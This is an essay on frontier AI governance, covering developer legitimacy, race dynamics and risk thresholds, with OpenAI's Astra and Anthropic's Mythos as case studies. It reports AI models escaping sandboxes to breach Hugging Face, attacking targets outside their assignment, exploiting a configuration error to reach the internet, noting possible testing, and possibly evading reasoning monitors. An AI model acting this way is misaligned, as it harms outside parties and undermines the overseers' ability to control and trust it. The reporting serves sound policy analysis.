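# Legitimacy, coordination and liability in frontier AI: three governance problems and the institutions that could address them

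## How a frontier developer decides on a risky system today

Frontier developers are the small number of companies that train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Sometimes a developer has a risky system, meaning a model whose training, use inside the company or release to customers carries a real chance of very large harm to people outside. In 2026, developers mostly decide for themselves whether to proceed with such systems.

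This arrangement has three problems. First, the company may lack legitimacy, the right to make a decision that binds or endangers others, because the people who would suffer the harm never gave it permission to run the risk. Legitimacy differs from competence, since a company can decide well without having had the right to decide, and from reputation, since the public can credit a company with a right it does not have. Second, rivalry creates a coordination problem, in which each developer might prefer that all of them take more care, yet none gains by doing so alone. The third problem concerns liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Liability should make a company weigh strangers' losses roughly as it weighs its own, but the company may not have to pay until years later, or may owe more than it could pay.

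Many proposed remedies rely on an external body that can inspect, judge, permit or stop a developer's decisions on risky systems. What such a body would add depends on what the developer already does internally.

### From test results to a decision

The central document is the safety framework, a policy in which a developer sets out the safeguards that dangerous capabilities require. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic and Meta have each published one, and they borrow from one another. The details differ, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows the whole process.

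A developer first chooses which dangerous capabilities to look for. OpenAI tracks those in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. A capability qualifies only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Testers must also be able to measure the capability, and the harm must be one that older tools could not cause in the same way and that is either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decides what its framework covers and can change it. When it revised the framework in 2025, it removed political persuasion, saying that the risk did not fit the definition.

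Each field has two thresholds. A model is High if it would significantly increase an existing danger, such as by giving a person with basic technical training real help in making a known biological weapon. It is Critical if it would open a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be sufficient at that level.

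These are thresholds of capability. A risk threshold would be something else: a stated probability and size of harm above which nobody may build or release the system. OpenAI's framework has no such number. The test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and people inside the company judge when they do. (Who ought to set a number, if there were to be one, is a question about authority more than about engineering.)

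Before deployment, OpenAI staff run automated evaluations on every model the framework covers. They test a version that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools, because they want to know what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound, since better techniques for drawing out a model's abilities may emerge later. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of leaders from across the company. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory trials or red-teaming, in which specialists try to make the model do harm.

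If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI produces a Safeguards Report that lists how the harm could occur, the protections against each route, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The advisory group then recommends release, more testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation.

The board of directors sits above leadership, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees major model releases, according to an update for the Paris AI summit (OpenAI, 2025). When OpenAI reorganised the committee, it named Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair and said that company leadership would brief the members on safety evaluations. The committee is independent of management in a way the advisory group is not. But it is not an external body in the sense used here, because its members are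 directors of the organisation whose product they review, and much of what they know about that product comes from the executives who want to launch it.

One provision allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

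The company decides whether to proceed at several points, the last of which is release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, in which models run in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments); internal deployment, in which employees use the model for practical work; and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. The advisory group and the board committee "may" take part in these reviews, so it is unclear how many decisions about internal use reach them.

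AI systems can cause harm before they are released. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that in July 2026 two models OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its newer monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The company ran this test itself and in hindsight, but the result suggests that controls on testing could have prevented the damage.

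### What outsiders can see, advise on or stop

Outsiders can see a good deal of this process, but mostly at the end. For major deployments, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the results for each tracked field and its reasons for deploying, with redactions to protect safety or trade secrets. Part of this openness is now a legal matter. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, is meant to meet the baseline requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Both cover how developers document their management of catastrophic or systemic risk.

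Outsiders advise when the company invites them. Under its framework, OpenAI brings in independent testers if it judges that a deployment warrants deeper testing and if such testers are "available and feasible". The advisory group can choose whether to seek an independent expert opinion. External tests can also come too late. In a survey of developers by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risk, one respondent said that external safety tests had finished only after broad internal deployment. If the danger lies in internal use, as at Hugging Face, tests on that schedule cannot prevent it.

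OpenAI's decision chain has no step at which an outsider's refusal would stop a system, though statutes may separately give governments that power. One release may have depended on government approval. A July 2026 report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, mentions in passing that OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 model after official approval. This is thin evidence, and OpenAI's account of its next major model describes no comparable step.

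### The GPT-6 Astra decision

That next model was GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Its staff had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal tests. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls, extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent (a system that acts through software tools), and promised that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model.

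OpenAI's response was narrower than its framework requires on a strict reading. On that reading, a Critical model calls for a halt in development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI allowed work that met the new controls to continue. The company could reply that "cannot rule out" is weaker than a finding, and that it was specifying the controls as it went. Both replies are reasonable. But the framework gives no outsider a say in how to read it, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported the same month that OpenAI was rewriting it.

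After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer. It restarted the large run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. These dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post published on 1 September. In that post, the company gave Astra a definite Critical rating, its first for any model, and judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

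The evidence for the rating was strong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report published at launch, describes a trial in which in-house experts had the model attack a widely used browser without hints. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some protections, and after another 12 hours it had one on the official release. Irregular, an outside security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which on its own might have been an argument for the lower rating, but OpenAI chose the more cautious one.

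Evidence that the safeguards would hold is harder to weigh. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor. That is a large improvement, but roughly one attempt in twelve still gets past this safeguard. OpenAI added classifiers that block dangerous answers and monitoring that can stop a task midway, and it initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

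External testers had limited time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. The institute could not finish testing how well monitors would catch the model misbehaving as an agent. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had three days and found little misbehaviour. It did not regard this as substantial evidence either way, because it had so little time and the model's reasoning so often referred to possibly being tested.

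OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. It says that an internal Safeguards Report, fuller than the public version, informed the advisory group's recommendation and leadership's conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient for launch. The system card included the testers' findings, but OpenAI did not need their agreement to launch. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, OpenAI conceded that models of Astra's class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, at least under adversarial conditions, so readers learned of this doubt and the release together.

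The same chain can also produce a refusal. On 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's later disclosures. At the end of the month OpenAI held back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation, its head of safety systems told CBS News. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited the company for this but objected that a private company should not make the choice.

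### The release case

The following example is invented, and its figures are not estimates for any real model. It expresses the interests of developers and outsiders in the same unit so that readers can compare them.

Two developers each have a model ready. Each can release it now or spend six months building safeguards first. Releasing now carries a 1% chance of $1 trillion in harm to outsiders, and waiting reduces that chance to 0.1%. (A trillion dollars is a few times the level at which OpenAI's framework starts to count economic damage as severe.) The earnings exclude any damages a court might later award. Expected harm, the chance of the harm multiplied by its size, is $10 billion for a model released now and $1 billion for one released after the wait.

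| What the developers do | Earnings | Expected harm to outsiders, both models together |
|---|---|---|
| Both release now | $5 billion each | $20 billion |
| Both wait | $4 billion each | $2 billion |
| One releases, the other waits | $7 billion for the one that releases, $2 billion for the one that waits | $11 billion |

If both developers wait, each earns $1 billion less than if both released immediately. Waiting reduces the expected harm to outsiders by $9 billion per model.

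## Whether developers have the authority to accept risk for others

A developer that waits six months in the release case has behaved well, because it has given up earnings and cut the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster from 1% to 0.1%. But it has also accepted the remaining 0.1% risk on behalf of people who do not work for it, do not own it and may never have heard of it.

Whether the company had the right to accept this risk for others is a separate question from whether waiting was wise or whether the public approves. A poll could measure approval, but that approval would not give the company the right, because the people who approve cannot consent to the risk for everyone else.

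### Where a right to decide could come from

The most demanding answer is that developers need the consent of the people they put at risk. In *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999), the philosopher A. John Simmons separated two claims that defenders of the state tend to merge. He argued that a state is justified if people have good reason to prefer it to having no state, but is legitimate towards a particular person only if that person has given it the right to rule, whatever its general merits. If the same holds for developers, even an excellent safety record does not give a company the right to endanger someone who has not consented.

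But hardly anyone passes this test, and Simmons accepted that existing states mostly fail it. Requiring consent is even harder for risk than for government, because ordinary life is full of small risks to strangers. Every driver slightly endangers every pedestrian they pass, and nobody could drive if each pedestrian had a veto. Driving is tolerable partly because most people both create the risk and benefit from being allowed to create it, a public authority writes the traffic laws, and injured pedestrians can claim compensation. Much less of this is true of a frontier model. Its developer can endanger people on every continent who pose no comparable danger to the developer, and some of them will never use its products.

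Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a more forgiving standard in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), which they wrote for bodies such as the World Trade Organization. Such a body needs the continuing consent of democratic states, rather than of everyone. It must also avoid serious injustice, do better than the feasible alternatives, and keep to its own stated rules and goals. Finally, it must give outsiders the information they need to judge it and let them challenge how it is held accountable. This is a fairer test for a developer because an institution could pass it.

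William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, argues that anyone facing a high-risk decision should seek the broadest legitimate authority the circumstances allow, and should at least involve people with no money or power at stake. He would also forbid imposing significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. He suggests, roughly, that benefits 1.1 times the harms would not be enough, because the calculation could easily be wrong, but that benefits ten times the harms might be.

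Outsiders may still be able to contest a company's decision after it is made. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that this requires the ability to organise, a separation of powers, and information from independent sources. Without these, a company has little reason to respond to objections. Saunders gives an example of a barrier to independent information. OpenAI once had departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose vested shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. It has since taken steps to undo this, but while the agreements lasted, the people best placed to warn the public had a strong reason to keep quiet.

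Companies have tried to fill the gap by consulting the public themselves. Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its Claude models, and Meta has piloted citizens' assemblies. Cohen and Suzor doubt that such exercises transfer much power, since the company chooses the participants and the questions and then decides what to do with the answers. Anthropic's participants voted on how Claude should behave, not on whether Anthropic should build or release it. A majority vote can also overlook a threat that falls mainly on a small group, even when it threatens something most people value, such as freedom from harassment.

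### The choice of who received Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic had to decide who should get Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic kept it from the public and gave it to selected organisations so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's programme page, *Claude Project Glasswing*, lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access.

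Every choice about this list shifted risk from some people to others. An organisation left off the list stayed exposed for longer because it could not use the model to fix its flaws early. But each organisation added was another place from which the model could leak.

Anthropic has a good claim to competence. By June its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, by the company's own count. It also refused a general release, saying that it lacked safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse and that, to its knowledge, so did every other developer. These are reasons to think that the restricted release was a sound decision, but they do not show that Anthropic had the authority to make it.

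The partners agreed to take part, but the people who rely on their software, or on the software of organisations left off the list, did not. Anthropic estimates that, for most of the partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people. Nobody could have asked them all, and discussing unrepaired flaws in public would have helped attackers. These reasons excuse the lack of individual consent, but they are a weaker excuse for leaving out public bodies, which can keep such flaws secret.

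In a fair procedure, someone without a stake in the outcome would have applied criteria set in advance. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced about 150 more recipients in over 15 countries. Anthropic said that a successful attack on these recipients' code could be catastrophic, and it required them to meet its security requirements. It acknowledged that the first group had underrepresented industries such as power, water and healthcare. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all launch partners, also sell access to the model through their cloud services. This does not prove favouritism, since these companies run much of the world's software, but a public agency making the same choice would have had to explain the overlap.

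Anthropic did answer to the government, though through an irregular process. In the spring the White House told the company that it opposed adding about 70 recipients, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The reported concerns were security and whether Anthropic had enough computing power. Anthropic told Axios that computing power was not a constraint and that it was discussing new recipients with the government. The larger expansion followed in June, after what the company described as close collaboration with the government and others. But the White House was not a neutral judge. In April, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the administration was seeking wider access to the model.

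The government then took a much blunter step, ordering Anthropic on 12 June to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order*, Anthropic said it had about 90 minutes to comply and could not separate the affected users in time, so it cut off everyone. Two weeks later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, decided that "certain trusted partners" could have Mythos 5 again, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026). A public official was now helping to choose the recipients, and all of those he approved were in the United States.

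Anthropic had invited ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, to join the programme, but after the June order it told the agency that it could no longer have access. Cisco and the security firm Dragos kept their access. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that the order did not explicitly mention Mythos Preview and that the criteria Anthropic applied are unknown. ENISA therefore had no published rule on which to base an objection, and press accounts mention no route of appeal.

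The best defence of Anthropic's initial decision in April is that it was an emergency. The company expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so defenders had little time, and no public body had a procedure ready. Someone who breaks a neighbour's window to put out a fire does not need permission first. The decision also looks defensible by Buchanan and Keohane's standard, because releasing the model to everyone or sharing it with no one would probably have been worse. But an emergency justifies acting only until a proper authority can take over, and access to a later version, Mythos 5.1, was still limited to a small set of vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

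### Who sets the acceptable level of risk

Technical and value judgments were hard to separate in the Mythos case, but a risk threshold makes the distinction clear. How likely a model is to cause a thousand deaths is a question of fact, however hard it is to answer, while choosing the probability above which nobody should release it is a value judgment. An engineer's training gives no special authority to make that judgment, and this is where the developer's lack of authority is most obvious.

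Other industries have numerical limits on risk. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which gives these examples, also shows how far such limits depend on values. Across industries and countries, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The Dutch nuclear rule lowers the permitted probability a hundredfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold, whereas a regulator that cared only about the average number of deaths would lower it tenfold. The Dutch rule reflects extra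 aversion to large accidents, which a society may reasonably have or lack.

Koessler and colleagues give five reasons for using thresholds in AI:

- A threshold concerns harm to society directly, whereas a model's capabilities are only a proxy for it.
- Companies can measure different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and divide their safety spending consistently.
- A threshold ties the risk estimate to a decision, so that a company cannot commission an estimate and then ignore it.
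- A limit set beforehand makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.
- Companies remain free to find better safeguards as the technology changes.

The researchers concede that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, because there have been few incidents to learn from and the gravest events are rare. General-purpose models also have so many uses that someone must decide which harms count against the developer. A company that must keep its estimated risk below a threshold has a reason to produce a low estimate. The researchers suggest having different assessors estimate different steps of a scenario (one might judge how likely an attacker is to acquire a pathogen and another how likely the attacker is to release it), which makes it harder to manipulate the overall estimate. The last objection they consider is that people disagree about values,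 such as what a life is worth or how much caution uncertainty calls for. They answer that companies already settle these questions implicitly whenever they release a model.

That last answer seems right, because without a threshold the company still makes the value judgment, but out of view. The difficulty of estimating risk is a more serious objection, and it is why Koessler and colleagues would let thresholds inform decisions but not dictate them. For now, they would mainly use thresholds to work out which capabilities should trigger which safeguards. They say that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set the thresholds, because the harm falls on people outside the company, but that companies should experiment with thresholds in the meantime.

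*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives this view partial support. Of the 379 experts invited, 166 took part in September and October 2024. Most of those invited belonged to an OECD expert network, and the others were AI researchers from outside it. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Between 126 and 128 of them answered the question about who should set thresholds.

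| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | 1.08 |

Of the 98 statements Schuett and colleagues put to participants, the one that would leave thresholds to AI companies alone scored lowest. Participants also agreed strongly (1.54) that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set. But they did not simply want governments to take over. They supported input from AI companies (1.12) and the people most affected by the risks (1.04) more strongly than input from the general public (0.66), and some worried that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute.

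These results show what one group of specialists found acceptable, but they don't establish who has the right to decide. Fewer than half of those invited took part, and the questionnaire had no question about whether thresholds were a good idea. Still, about a fifth of the participants who gave their sector worked in the private sector, so the rejection of company control did not come only from academics and officials.

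### What can be said for the developers

Developers have several replies to the charge that they lack authority, and some of them succeed in part.

One argument for letting developers accept risk for others is that every industry imposes risk on strangers. Airlines and chemical companies must obey the general law, but they do not need permission from everyone who lives under a flight path or near a shipment. This shows that a developer does not need each person's consent. It is weaker support for self-government by developers, because companies in those industries seldom choose the acceptable level of risk. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. They found that government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable, companies must demonstrate that they meet the standard, and outside inspectors check. American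 nuclear operators, for example, must show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 a year.

A developer could also argue that lawmakers in California and the European Union may have deliberately left the final judgment to companies when they required developers to document how they manage catastrophic risk. This argument has some merit, and it gives developers a better claim than they would have if no legislature had considered frontier AI. But requiring a company to document a risk is far from permitting it to take as much risk as it chooses. And no legislature can accept a risk on behalf of people in other countries.

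Customers and investors have consented to the risk, which answers the objection as far as their own losses go. A bank that buys an AI agent knowing its faults has little ground to complain that nobody asked it. But a hospital that never bought the model has given no such consent, and it can still be attacked by someone who did buy it. Customers and investors also share in the gains, so their agreement is little evidence that the bargain is fair to those who bear only the risk.

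A more substantial argument for giving developers this authority is that they know the most about the models they build. They also see how people use them, and a less informed body might allow something dangerous or forbid something useful. This is a good reason to give developers a large part in estimating risk, but their knowledge is incomplete. Koessler and colleagues point out that governments hold the intelligence about hostile groups and weak points in society. Saunders adds that people who have spent years building something and making it safe find it hard to think critically about its dangers. Most importantly, knowing the most about a risk does not give developers the authority to accept it for others, just as a surgeon who understands an operation far better than the patient still needs the patient's agreement.

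The hardest objection to answer is that governments may do no better than developers. In the comments on an article in the online magazine Persuasion, one reader complained of a "legitimacy gap" in Anthropic's handling of its model. Another replied that the US government has mismanaged medicine, education and pandemics and barely understands AI. The second reader preferred the example of Underwriters Laboratories, an industry-created body, which they credited with an extraordinary record in electrical safety. The Mythos episode partly supports these doubts about government. An order aimed at foreign nationals, with 90 minutes to comply, ended in a shutdown for every customer. The experts in the survey also leaned against leaving thresholds to governments alone.

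If governments are incapable, the developers' position improves under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, which compares an institution with the feasible alternatives. It is still insufficient, because doing better than a bad government is only one of several conditions, and a developer would also have to let outsiders see and challenge its reasons. The failings of governments count against handing them the decision without safeguards, but they do not make a private company a representative of the people it endangers. People can challenge a government's bad decision in an election or in court, but outsiders cannot vote out a developer's board.

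### The 0.1% that remains

In the release case, releasing now fails even a crude cost-benefit comparison, because a developer earns at most $7 billion while its model causes $10 billion in expected harm. If both developers wait, each earns $4 billion and causes $1 billion in expected harm, so releasing later passes. It would still fall short of the tenfold margin Saunders has in mind unless customers also gained a good deal. The developer also receives the $4 billion, while the $1 billion in expected harm falls on outsiders.

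Whether a 0.1% chance of losing $1 trillion is acceptable depends on how averse a society is to very large losses. Suppose the most it would tolerate is a 10% chance of losing $10 billion, an expected loss of $1 billion. If only expected loss matters, it should also tolerate a 0.1% chance of losing $1 trillion, and the developer may release the model. If it instead limits large disasters as strictly as the Dutch nuclear rule does, the limit for a $1 trillion loss falls to 0.001%, and the model's risk is a hundred times too high. Developers cannot find out which rule is correct by testing the model further.

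A developer that picks the rule decides how much risk other people bear, and it earns $4 billion if it picks the lenient one. The developer should estimate the risk, here 0.1%, and let others check the estimate. A regulator with a public mandate, whose decisions can be challenged in court, could accept the risk for the residents of its own country. But a trillion-dollar failure of widely used software would also harm people in other countries, and no international body now has the power to accept the risk for them.

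## Why waiting alone is costly for a developer

Even a developer that wants to wait has to consider what its rival will do in the meantime. In the release case, a developer that waits while its rival releases earns $2 billion instead of the $5 billion it could have earned by releasing too.

### The release case as a game

If the two developers care only about earnings, they have nothing to coordinate. Each earns more by releasing, whether its rival waits ($7 billion rather than $4 billion) or releases ($5 billion rather than $2 billion). Both also earn more when both release than when both wait, so if they discussed it they would agree to release. The $20 billion in expected harm falls on other people.

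Now suppose each developer counts a fifth of the expected harm from its own model as its own loss, perhaps because its managers fear a lawsuit or don't want to hurt anyone. This loss is $2 billion if the developer releases now and $0.2 billion if it waits. Subtracting these losses from the earnings gives the following payoffs.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | $3.8 billion each | A gets $1.8 billion, B gets $5 billion |
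| **A releases** | A gets $5 billion, B gets $1.8 billion | $3 billion each |

Both developers now prefer waiting together to releasing together, but each gets $1.2 billion more by releasing, whatever the other does. If B waits, A gets $5 billion by releasing and $3.8 billion by waiting. If B releases, A gets $3 billion by releasing and $1.8 billion by waiting. B's payoffs are the same. Both therefore release, and each ends up $0.8 billion worse off than if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

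The dilemma arises only if each developer counts between a ninth and a third of the harm (about $1.1 billion to $3.3 billion of the $10 billion). In that range, both want an agreement to wait, but neither will keep it. If each counts less, both still prefer to release together. If each counts more, each waits whatever the other does, and no agreement is necessary. Whether the law could make them count that much is a question about liability.

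The example assumes that the developers are identical, choose once and at the same time, know all the figures, and cannot make a binding promise. It also assumes that six months of work on safeguards cuts the risk, and that each developer counts only the harm from its own model. Counting the harm from the rival's model too would make joint waiting more attractive, but it wouldn't change either developer's choice, because neither can stop the other.

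The assumption that matters most is that developers choose only once, since real developers face each other again with every new model. Suppose each threatens to release immediately in every later round if the other does not wait. A developer that releases immediately then gains $1.2 billion once but loses $0.8 billion in each later round. Waiting is worthwhile if the developer values the next round at least 60% as much as the present one.

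In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) warn that modelling AI development as a one-off game makes cooperation look harder than it is. But they add that very fast progress would make development more like a single game, because a developer that falls behind may get no later round in which to retaliate. To retaliate, developers must also be able to see what their rivals have done. A developer can hardly punish a rival for skipping safety tests if nobody outside the rival knows it skipped them.

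### Races, and the least cautious developer

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled caution as a sliding scale rather than a choice between waiting and releasing. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from none to complete. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's level of care is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Every team regards a disaster as the worst outcome, but each would rather win than see a rival win safely. The researchers call the strength of that preference enmity.

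In this model, more teams and more enmity can both raise the risk of disaster, especially when winning depends more on cutting corners than on skill. More information about rivals' skill also raises the risk. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell how much safety it would have to give up to win. Once teams can see each other's skill, a leader with a rival close behind knows it must cut corners to stay ahead, and only a leader with a long lead can be safe and still win.

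In the model, information about skill is harmful, but Askell and colleagues argue that information about a company's intentions and conduct can build the trust that cooperation needs. Current practice is roughly the opposite of what this suggests, since frontier developers publish their models' test scores at every launch but outsiders find it much harder to check their safeguards.

The model also includes a finishing line, but Askell and colleagues doubt that AI development has one. It may be an endless race to stay ahead. They also concede that being first is not always an advantage, since a later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If being first is worth little, the pressure to cut corners is weak.

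A bad release can happen even when nobody gains by being first. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They considered several people who all want the common good and can each take a risky step alone, such as publishing research that might help someone make a dangerous virus. Each person estimates the step's value, with some error, and acts if it looks beneficial. The step then happens if even one of them is too optimistic.

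Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 41%. If three of the five had to agree before a release, the chance would be about 0.9%. In practice, the gap would be smaller because developers use similar tests and are likely to miss the same things. This problem is worst when one release is enough to do the harm, as when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and cannot take them back.

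As a remedy, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that each person give weight to what the others have concluded, even when their own judgment favours acting. That is hard to ask of a company whose rivals profit when it hesitates.

### What would make cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, identify five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Each corresponds to something in the release case.

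| Factor | In the release case |
|---|---|
| Each trusts the other to wait | Not enough by itself |
| Waiting together is valuable | $3.8 billion each |
| Waiting alone costs little | The lone waiter gets only $1.8 billion |
| Releasing alone gains little | The lone releaser gets $5 billion |
| Releasing together is bad for both | $3 billion each |

Trust alone is not enough to make a developer wait, because releasing is worth $1.2 billion more even if it is certain its rival will wait. Trust would matter if, for example, customers turned away from a developer that released alone, so that it got $3.5 billion instead of $5 billion. A developer would then wait if it were more than 80% sure that its rival would. If customers also rewarded a developer that waited alone with an extra $1 billion, that threshold would fall to 40%.

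Drug companies also want to reach the market first, but they do not usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues argue that the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. The companies compete just as hard, but they have to meet a higher minimum standard.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds the same weakness in preparations for an accident. Developers' safety frameworks concentrate on preventing harm and include little about how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed. A company that invests in preparing for a joint response pays for it while everyone shares the benefit, so each has a reason to leave it to the others. Uncertainty makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments on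 climate cooperation in which people who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate still stopped contributing when they did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay.

Mengesha proposes a public register where developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file their plans for particular emergencies. A company might also post a bond that it would lose if it broke its promise. In the release case, each developer would wait if releasing early meant losing a bond of more than $1.2 billion. A register without bonds would help less, because a developer that knows its rival's plan still gains by releasing.

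### Promises and pauses in 2026

Mengesha describes the frameworks as containing firm commitments to halt when safeguards are missing, but that description soon became outdated for Anthropic. In February 2026, the company released version 3.0 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

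This is what the race model predicts, since a leader can be careful only when its lead is long. In the terms of the release case, the old pledge committed Anthropic to absorb the $1.8 billion if necessary. One reasonable defence of dropping it is that a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one. But a promise to pause is most useful when rivals are close, because that is when a company is most tempted to carry on, and the new policy releases Anthropic from the promise in those conditions. Mengesha notes that an earlier provision already let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without them, as OpenAI can under its own framework.

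OpenAI paused on its own that summer, after the Hugging Face breach. It lost training time, but the pauses did not prevent the launch of Astra. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September was a larger sacrifice, because OpenAI gave up a planned release while its rivals kept selling their newest models. Both cases differ somewhat from the example of a developer waiting alone, because OpenAI had a private reason to stop. It had just had an accident, and a second one would have hurt OpenAI as well as other people.

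In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for a general slowdown. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that in the Hugging Face breach, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had assigned to them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

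Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He now believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on safety. His view supports one assumption in the release case, that waiting has some benefit.

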